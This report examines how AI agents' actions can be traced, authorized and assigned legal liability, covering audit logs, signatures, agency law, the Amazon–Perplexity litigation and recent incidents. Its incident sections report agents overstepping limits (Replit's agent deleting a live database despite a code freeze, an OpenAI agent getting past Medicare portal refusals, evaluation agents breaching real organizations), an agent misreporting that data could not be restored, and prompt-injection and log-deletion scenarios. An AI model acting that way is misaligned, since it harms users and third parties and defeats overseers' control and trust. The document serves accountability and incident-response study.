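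### When a hijacked agent's log looks normal

A second log exposes false records, but it helps much less when an attacker gets an agent to misuse authority it really has, because every log may then be accurate.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, describes such a case. An organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Because these actions run under a trusted agent's identity, the audit logs "appear legitimate", which delays detection.

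An investigator who checks one of those payments field by field finds the right agent, a valid credential and a permitted action. The payment system's log agrees with the agent's, but neither records where the instruction came from. If the logs included the tool outputs that the agent read before each payment, the investigator could find where the attacker's text entered.

The guidance recommends using independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs, and issuing alerts when an agent's behaviour differs from its stated intentions. Comparing reports with logs would not catch a fraudulent payment that the agent reported accurately. An alert might, unless the attacker also gave the agent a plausible reason for paying. Comparing payments with purchase orders that the agent cannot edit would be a stronger test, because the attacker would have to forge the orders as well.

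Attackers may also try to use the agent to remove the evidence. In another scenario from the guidance, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security updates to also "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

### What a signature proves

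Non-repudiation requires evidence that would convince a third party, which a secret shared by two parties cannot provide. If the assistant and the mail service use the same key to authenticate messages, either could have created a given message, and the assistant's operator can blame the service. A public-key signature avoids this problem because only someone with the private key can create it, and anyone with the public key can check it.

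The six agencies recommend mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates, "to ensure non-repudiation". Mutual TLS does not ensure this, because after the connection opens, it protects messages with keys that both ends share, so either end could have created them. The service can be confident about who sent a request, but a recording of the traffic would not prove it to a court. A signature on each request, which the service keeps, is better evidence.

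Even a valid signature proves only that somebody used a particular key on particular data. To conclude that the user authorized the message to Bob, an investigator also has to establish that:

1. the key belonged to the user and nobody had stolen it;
2. the user, and not software acting in her name, caused it to sign;
3. the screen showed her the same recipient and attachment that the signature covers;
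4. she read and understood them.

Good key storage helps with the first point, and a fresh login at approval helps with the second. For the third, the system can sign the exact text it displayed together with the action's arguments. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists a mismatch between the approved and executed actions among the problems that audit evidence should expose. A log cannot establish the fourth, especially when a user has stopped reading prompts.

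Zhao treats the click in the chat window as weak evidence because the agent's own interface recorded it. The AIMS draft states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". A grant from the authorization server is stronger evidence because a separate system recorded the approval and its limits.

### How many agents can be traced

Only indirect figures exist on how many deployed agents an investigator could trace. Dai and colleagues examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework writes it, and the other thirteen keep no such log. A model made these judgements and had to quote the relevant code. A second model agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave the other partial credit. People checked a sample of the audit but did not review this question.

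Agents built with any of these frameworks may still be traceable, because a company can add its own gateway and logs. But many organizations seem not to have done so. Only a minority of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported any logging or auditing. In a May 2026 survey of 275 technology and security leaders in US federal agencies, cited by Kovalsky of the security company Netskope, only 24% reported high or complete visibility into AI activity that goes through programming interfaces, which agents commonly use. Netskope sponsored the survey and sells products in this area. Visibility is also a looser standard than being able to trace an action to the person who authorized it.

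Log formats also differ. *Agent Flight Recorder* mentions an IETF draft for a common agent log with hash chaining and optional signatures. A common format would make it easier to combine logs from several companies, but each company would still have to record the right events.

### Logs as a privacy risk

A log detailed enough to answer all these questions is itself sensitive. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, it may contain the full task, the model's reasoning, personal data from retrieved documents and the contents of tokens, which makes it a valuable target. In the report task, someone who could read the log might obtain the sales records without having permission to open them.

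One response is to record less. Zhao recommends that the second log keep only the fields needed to decide the question, and that access and retention be limited. To check recipients, the mail gateway could log the addresses, the grant and a hash of the attachment, but not the summary itself. That log would not help an investigator find the planted line, so the company might keep the documents the agent read in a separate store with fewer readers and a shorter retention period.

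Deleting old entries normally breaks a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by computing the chain from decisions and hashes of the content, and storing the content separately in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. The remaining entries still pass verification.

*aiAuthZ* presents this as a way to erase a person's data while keeping an unbroken audit history. Whether the data is fully erased depends on what remains, since an entry may still show that a named user's agent contacted somebody at a certain time. A plain hash of an email address also offers little protection, because anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and check for a match.

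Adding a random value to each field before hashing it prevents such guessing and also allows selective disclosure. For each field $f_j$ in an entry, the system picks a random $r_j$ and puts only this value in the chain:

$$c_j = H(r_j, f_j)$$

If an auditor needs to know who received the summary, the company hands over the recipient's address and its random value. The auditor recomputes $c_j$ to confirm that the system originally logged this address, without seeing the attachment or the user's instruction. The company could still refuse to disclose an embarrassing field, so the auditor needs the right to demand it.

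Differential privacy, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also mentions, adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any individual. A company could use it to publish roughly how many messages its agents sent to outsiders. It cannot help identify the agent that wrote to Bob, because it is designed to hide individual events.

Data on a blockchain is hard to erase, so *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* keeps sensitive records elsewhere and puts only their hashes on the chain.

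A retention period that protects the user can also hinder an investigation. Suppose the company erases message contents after 90 days and learns of the leak on day 100. The log can still show that the assistant sent Bob an attachment, but the company can no longer read its copy. If Bob hands over his copy, the company can hash it and confirm that it is the same file.

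## Who may give permission, and who answers for harm

Who has to pay for the leak to Bob depends on contracts, statutes and court decisions, so the company could not work it out from even a perfect log alone.

A technical record of authorization may not match the legal position. A user may have to pay for a purchase she never authorized because the seller had good reason to think she had. A token she validly signed may also have no legal effect if it grants something she had no right to give, such as access to a website whose owner has refused it.

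### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency determines when one person's acts bind another. The terms "principal" and "agent" have different meanings there than in access control for AI agents. In agency law, the agent is a person who acts on behalf of another person, the principal.

An agent has *actual authority* when he reasonably believes, from the principal's words or conduct, that she wants him to act as he does. This definition comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of US law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow. A human buyer whose employer tells him to spend up to $100 has no actual authority to spend $400.

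*Apparent authority* depends on what the principal led other people to believe. If the employer introduced the buyer to a seller without mentioning the limit, the seller may be able to hold the employer to the $400 purchase. South and colleagues explain that this doctrine lets people trade without checking every agent's instructions. The seller's belief must be reasonable, and under the Restatement it must also result from something the principal said or did, so a stranger cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

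An AI agent is not a legal agent in this sense. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A legal agent agrees to act for the principal, owes her loyalty and can be sued, but software can do none of these things. A human agent who exceeds his authority when buying for a principal usually has to compensate the seller if she is not bound by the purchase, because by acting for her he implicitly promised that he had the authority. When an AI agent exceeds its limits, the seller has no such agent to sue, so the loss falls on the user, the seller or one of the companies behind the software.

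South and colleagues are unsure how courts will adapt these doctrines, because intent and consent are hard to apply to autonomous systems. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging the people and companies that use AI by objective standards, such as reasonable care, so that courts would not need to find an intention in the software. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, will work for systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret.

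South and colleagues propose a technical remedy. If a service can verify what the user delegated, it can rely less on appearances. This works when the delegation includes the user's limit. A seller who receives a token with a $100 ceiling cannot reasonably believe that the agent may spend $400. But if the token permits purchases without stating a limit, the user's signature strengthens the seller's argument that the agent was authorized, so verifiable delegation can bind a user more firmly to a grant that was too broad.

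Courts can hold a company liable for software it offers the public without a theory of AI agency. South and colleagues discuss a case in which a customer relied on wrong information from Air Canada's chatbot, and the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in 2024 because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned inaccurate information, not an agent that exceeded a customer's instructions.

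### Contracts that no person reviews

US law settled decades ago that software can form a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that 49 states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or answers a transaction without a person's review. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract does not lose legal effect merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

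When the assistant buys a dataset, the seller has to show that the purchase counts as the user's act. Under UETA, the seller can show this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. A login with the user's password is some evidence that she made the purchase. A token that names both her and the assistant is stronger evidence, because the seller can show that it dealt with this assistant and relied on the limits in the token.

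UETA also lets some people avoid the effects of mistakes, as South and colleagues describe. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and one ignores it, the other may be able to avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent may also get relief if the system gave them no chance to correct it. For example, a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page can notify the seller promptly and return the goods.

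Neither rule clearly protects a user whose own agent makes the mistake. The drafters were thinking of a person dealing with a company's machine. If the assistant orders 11 copies, the user has made no error in dealing with the seller's system, and the seller may have offered a confirmation page that the assistant clicked through. The user would have a better case if she and the seller had agreed beforehand that she must separately confirm orders above $100. South and colleagues suggest that authenticated delegation could serve as such a procedure.

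### When the user says yes and the website says no

A user can decide how much of her own money an agent may spend. An online shop may also have a say in whether the agent can use her account there, because the shop owns the computers that host the account. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, have been in court since November 2025 over Perplexity's shopping agent, which accesses Amazon's online store with the customer's permission but against Amazon's wishes.

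*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), an opinion for the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, concerns the Assistant, an optional agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet. The browser runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and it objected again afterwards. Identifying the Assistant in the browser's user-agent string would have allowed Amazon to block it, but Perplexity chose not to do so.

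Amazon's case rests partly on its right to control its own store. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon (2025) also objected on security grounds in a cease-and-desist letter of October 31. It said that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for data security, and that hiding the agent interfered with Amazon's efforts to manage the risk. Amazon added that Comet served customers worse, for instance by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery.

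Perplexity argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet*. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports the company's claim that login details stay on the user's device and never reach its servers. Perplexity also questioned Amazon's motives, complaining that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on the site, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon sells its own shopping agents, so both companies have a commercial interest in whether agents inherit their users' permissions.

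Both sides accept that a customer may shop in her own account, but they disagree about whether that permission covers any software she chooses. A screen reader also operates a website for its user, and few people would say it needs the shop's consent. Amazon can reply that a screen reader does not take instructions from another company's servers.

### What the courts have decided

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. For the CFAA claim, Amazon must show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer and that it did so without authorization.

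In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Search Engine Journal notes that she treated the two permissions as separate requirements. The order barred Comet from password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected there. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal.

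On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. Smith's reasoning has three main steps:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organization. The Assistant is a tool, so it cannot be the one that accesses Amazon.
2. To access a computer is to enter it. The customer enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, while Perplexity's servers only receive her screenshots and send back instructions.
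3. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve ambiguities against liability. Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity to break in.

For the second step, the court relied on a technical description in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), which supported Perplexity. According to the brief, only the browser communicates with Amazon's server.

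Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that let people manage several social networks in one place. With its users' permission, Power Ventures caused messages to go out through Facebook. It continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the Ninth Circuit held it liable. Smith distinguishes that case because the court assumed without discussion that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. But the earlier decision still stands, so a company that accesses a site itself cannot safely rely on its users' permission once the site has refused.

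Because the court found no access by Perplexity, it did not decide whether a customer's permission can replace Amazon's. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026), who had called the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents, writes that the Ninth Circuit appears to agree. But Smith faults the lower court's analysis of access, not its distinction between the two permissions.

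Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* says the decision suggests that a developer is not automatically responsible for what its agent does, even when the developer's servers guide it. That is a fair reading for hacking claims, but the opinion expressly leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. It also leaves open whether different facts could show that Perplexity controls the Assistant enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself.

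Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then filed an amended complaint on September 21, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1 the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). At this stage, a court decides only whether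 the allegations would amount to a valid claim if true, so Amazon still has to prove them.

Amazon can also use contract law to keep agents out. Smith notes that the decision does not affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorized agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". According to Constantin, Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said when it launched Muse that the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

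The customer accepted those conditions. If the law treats her as the person who enters the store, she may also be breaking its rules by bringing an agent. The August ruling protects her choice of software from the hacking laws, but Amazon could still close her account.

### A $400 purchase under a $100 limit

Disputes over money involve more parties. Suppose the user works for herself and subscribes to an assistant that another company runs. She tells it to spend no more than $100 on market data. It buys a dataset for $400 through a payment tool from a third company, using a model from a fourth. All four could bear some responsibility:

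| Party | Reason to hold it responsible | Evidence it would need in its defence |
|---|---|---|
| User | She let the assistant deal with the seller, and the seller may have had no way to know the limit | The grant in force at the time, proof that the seller received the limit, and the absence of any approval for $400 |
| Company that runs the assistant | It accepted a spending limit and did not enforce it | A log showing that the limit was checked or that the user raised it, and the terms she accepted |
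| Model developer | The model ignored a clear instruction in an ordinary use | The model version, its exact input, and documentation that warned against relying on it to enforce limits |
| Payment tool provider | The tool ignored a limit or changed the amount | The request it received, showing $400 and no ceiling, and the matching charge |

The result depends mainly on where the limit was set. If it existed only in the prompt, the payment tool carried out a valid request and the seller saw nothing wrong. The user would probably have to pay the seller and then try to recover $300 from the company that runs the assistant. Her claim would be stronger if the company had advertised spending limits. The company could blame the model developer, but the developer would answer that the company chose to rely on a model when ordinary software could have checked the price against the limit.

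If the payment request contained the $100 ceiling and the tool ignored it, the tool provider is the most obvious party to pursue, and its own log may be the best evidence. If the seller also received the ceiling, the user can argue that the seller had no reason to believe the agent had authority to spend more.

A record that the user clicked "allow" for $400 would normally defeat her claim, even if it was the sixtieth prompt of the day, unless she could show that the screen misstated or hid the amount. Even without an approval, she could lose her objection by keeping and using the dataset, because agency law lets a principal accept an unauthorized act afterwards. If a prompt injection was involved, the attacker would also be responsible, but attackers are often impossible to find. The other four parties would then argue over who should have guarded against the attack.

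If she paid by credit card, US law limits her liability for unauthorized use to $50. The Truth in Lending Act defines unauthorized use as use by a person, other than the cardholder, who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. The assistant's purchase may not fit this definition, for the same two reasons as before. She gave the assistant access to the card, which suggests at least apparent authority. And if software is a tool and not a person, as Smith held for the hacking law, a court might find that she made the purchase herself.

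### Binding rules in Europe and California

None of these doctrines was written for AI agents. Several newer laws address AI or software directly and, unlike NIST's guidance, are binding:

| Law | When it applies | Agents it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | From December 2, 2027 for listed sensitive uses, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | Agents that, for example, rank job applicants or assess people's credit |
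| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | To products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | Most commercial agent software, when a defect injures a person or damages her property or private data |
| California's AB 316 | Since January 1, 2026 | Any AI system that a plaintiff in a California civil case blames for harm |

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging and design the systems so that people can oversee and stop them. Organizations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The first of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The Omnibus took effect on July 27, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026).

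Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so autonomy alone does not put an agent in that category. The report assistant would probably fall outside it, but the duties would apply if the company used the assistant to screen job applicants. The Act relies on regulators and fines for enforcement. These provisions give a victim no claim for compensation, though missing logs could still hurt a company in an ordinary lawsuit.

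The Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into their national laws, covers compensation and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a company refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. These rules help injured people when an agent's maker controls all the records.

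The directive can make the assistant's maker and the developer of a defective model inside it liable, but only for certain kinds of damage to individuals. An agent that wiped a customer's family photographs could lead to a claim. The directive excludes purely financial loss, so the $300 overspend could not lead to one. Neither could the company's loss of confidentiality when Bob reads the summary.

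AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not by itself make anyone liable. The plaintiff still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that its own actions did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

In its defence, Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that the Assistant has no intent apart from what the user directs it to do, and so attributed its actions to the customer. AB 316 does not forbid that argument, because Perplexity did not claim that the Assistant had acted on its own. In the $400 purchase, none of the four parties could blame the assistant's autonomy, but each could still blame the other three. The outcome would depend on the records each had kept.

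## What recent incidents show

Real incidents rarely leave records as complete as the ones in the report task. For each case below, the main questions are what someone had authorized, what software enforced, what the logs recorded, who noticed, and how long it took for the people affected to be told. The answers mean different things for products in customer use than for agents a developer is still training or evaluating, because in an evaluation the developer may have deliberately removed safeguards or told the agent to attack a practice target.

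### Deployed products

Drift is a sales chat agent made by Salesloft. Customers gave it OAuth tokens for their accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Kovalsky recounts that in August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from more than 700 organizations, then searched the data for more credentials. The attackers used the tokens directly, so they didn't have to trick the agent's model.

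Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens because they were valid. But the tokens allowed more access than any single Drift workflow needed, so authorization had failed before the theft. Kovalsky calls the general problem "authority drift". An agent inherits access from the systems it connects to, developers add tools to it, and broad permissions are quicker to set up than narrow ones, but nobody reviews the agent's total access.

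Kovalsky also writes that nobody had to breach Drift itself, but Salesloft says an intruder had access to its code repositories between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens there. Tying the tokens to private keys might not have helped, because an intruder inside those systems could have taken the keys too.

Google's threat intelligence team dated the thefts from August 8 to at least August 18. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20, 12 days after the first known theft and about five months after the attackers first got into Salesloft. The attackers deleted some traces of their queries, but Google said the underlying logs survived, so customers could still investigate what had been taken. Because the attackers had used Drift's own tokens, investigators needed other clues, such as network addresses, to tell the thefts from Drift's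 normal activity.

The other well-known case from 2025 involved no attacker. In July, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was building an application with it and posting about the experiment. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission.

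The freeze existed only in the conversation, and the agent still had a connection to the live database that let it delete data. A spending limit written in a prompt has the same weakness. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything.

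Lemkin discovered the loss himself. The agent told him that he could not restore the database, but he tried the restore function and it worked. An investigator who had relied on the agent's account would have recorded a permanent loss.

There is less public evidence on deployed products in 2026. In October, OpenCode, which offers a coding agent, told some users of its hosted service that their keys for outside providers had been exposed. The company said 1.4% of users were affected, and some users reported unauthorized charges of up to $1,700 in one night. These details come from Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. The article argues from this case that only the provider that issued a key can cancel it, usually at the request of an account holder who may not know about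 the leak. That is true of API keys in general, but the summary is too brief to establish what OpenCode's users had authorized or what the company's logs recorded.

### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute. The agent then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme.

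The agent's task covered research, and the portal offers some statistics to anyone, but nobody had authorized the agent to go further. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed government sites "in ways they were not authorised to". The portal refused some requests, but the agent found a way around the refusals. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept no for an answer" (quoted in Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). The agent obtained non-public statistics and internal files, but OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

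The access took place on June 18 in the United States, which was June 19 in Australia. The Australian government learned of it in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| August 11 | OpenAI detects the access | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 84 |
| September 11 | The agency's security team reads the email | 85 |
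| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 89 |
| About September 19 | The Prime Minister's office hears of it | 93 |
| September 24 | Albanese announces the breach | 98 |

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) gives the detection date, and the tabled documents show that OpenAI had an internal record by August 12. OpenAI staff found the access while reviewing what the company described as billions of training and evaluation runs, a review it started only after a different incident, at Hugging Face, in July. OpenAI must therefore have kept usable logs, and the agent's actions were on record for almost eight weeks before anyone noticed them.

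Better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days, but not the next 30, when OpenAI already knew about the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company has said that it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Part of the delay was also on the government's side, because OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia had not detected the breach, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

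Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae reports that Kwon credited this change with enabling the company to notify the state of New South Wales within 48 hours of another improper access. That is much faster than 84 days, but it is only one case and relies on the company's own testimony.

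On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not release the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one recommendation, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

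### Evaluations that reached real organizations

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports the disclosure and adds that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

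Breaking into systems is often the task in a cybersecurity evaluation, but the agent is authorized to attack only practice targets. The test environment must be configured to keep it from reaching anything else, and in these incidents the configuration failed to contain the models. A model told to expect a simulated company may have no reliable way to recognize a real one, so a written instruction to stay inside the exercise cannot replace a network that blocks access to everything outside it.

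At least three months passed between the earliest breach and the public disclosure. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic also searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that the company had found no similar cases on Australian sites. Like OpenAI, Anthropic could search far back in its records once it decided to do so.

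OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between July 11 and 13 during a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. It disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

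Accounts of the agents' motives differ, even with detailed records. According to the article that Lebanon24 summarizes, the agents were looking for solutions to problems they could not solve. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded in an August 2026 investigation that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scoring worked.

### What counts as a control incident

Three US agencies have defined such cases: NIST, CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and the NSA (National Security Agency). Their definition appeared on October 16, 2026, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order directs US agencies to write that term, or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response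 Practices* explains. An "SI agent" is therefore an AI agent, and the term does not imply that it surpasses people.

An *SI control incident* has to meet three conditions:

1. One or more agents take significant actions.
2. The actions are uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take them.
3. The actions compromise rules, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to limit the task or preserve human oversight.

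The rules can be implicit, and an incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organization. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to an incident but did not.

The second condition excludes actions that result from an adversary's prompt injection or from a backdoor deliberately planted in the model. A footnote classifies these actions as instructed because somebody directed them. The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another organization's computers without being told to.

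Attacks and control incidents are worth separating because they need different fixes. In the report task, suppose the assistant sends the summary to Bob because of a planted instruction. That is an attack, and the fix is to keep untrusted text from influencing who receives the summary. If there was no such instruction and the assistant added Bob because it decided he would find the summary useful, the disclosure could be a control incident. The company would then have to investigate why the model disregarded "only to Alice" and whether other copies would do the same.

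The mail service's log could be identical in both cases. The BeyondTrust article argues that this makes the distinction hard to apply. During an incident, investigators usually have an identity, its permissions and a list of actions, but not the agent's reason for acting. It is sensible to contain the agent first and classify the incident after checking for a planted instruction.

The agencies' descriptions also differ slightly. NSA's announcement (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. Read literally, that description would include many prompt injections and exclude incidents that the operator contained before they had any outside effect. The definition in the guidance is more precise.

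By that definition, the Medicare access was a control incident and the Drift theft was not. The deletion by Replit's agent also seems to qualify, since the definition covers agents in use and the agent broke an explicit freeze. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although it says the practices may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents.

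The focus is narrow partly because other publications are meant to cover related topics. NIST plans to update its general incident guidance and may include one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. CISA (2026) and its partners had already released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May for companies that deploy agents.

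### The ten practices and their critics

The agencies say the practices should help the industry prevent, prepare for and respond quickly to incidents in which AI systems do not act as intended or authorized. All ten practices are voluntary, and they cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Most adapt ordinary security methods.

Several recommendations closely match the failures above. Developers should limit network access to a list of permitted destinations where possible, and expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes. According to a summary in the National Law Review, they should monitor the model, the software that runs it, the host machine and the network, and keep the agents away from the monitors and their logs. The logs should be time-stamped, tamper-resistant and complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did, including the actions that a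 control rejected. In the Medicare case, a run of refusals from government sites might have alerted someone before the agent got in.

Before restarting, developers should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If the incident happened during training, they also have to avoid teaching the model to hide similar behaviour.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance neglects the outsiders these incidents affect and the identity logs they would need. He points to delays of 72 days, 84 days and about four months in disclosed cases. Parnes is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor, so he has a commercial interest in how victims investigate breaches.

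The complaint about outsiders is only partly fair. The guidance tells developers to set up a channel for reports from affected third parties. It also tells them to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if that party was not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the people responding. But these instructions are all for developers, so an organization like Services Australia would still have to wait for the developer to notice, unless it could detect the agent on its own.

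Identity logs, which record which account or token made each request, are central to a case like Drift, where thieves used genuine tokens. They would have helped less in the Medicare case, because the agent got in without a private account or password. The agency would have needed records of what its server did, and someone to examine them. In its article, BeyondTrust takes nearly the opposite view to Parnes, calling identity the guidance's strongest subject even though the guidance seldom uses the word.

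### Why the cases give no failure rate

All of these incidents are public because a company, a victim or a government disclosed them. Lemkin happened to be posting about his project. OpenAI found the Medicare access because another incident had prompted a search. If an agent exceeded its permissions without causing visible damage, and the company never searched its logs, the incident would not appear here.

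Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of comparable tasks that agents attempted. The 700 organizations in the Drift case were victims of one theft, so they don't count as 700 agent failures. Even if a developer disclosed ten incidents in a million runs, there could have been 90 more that nobody noticed.

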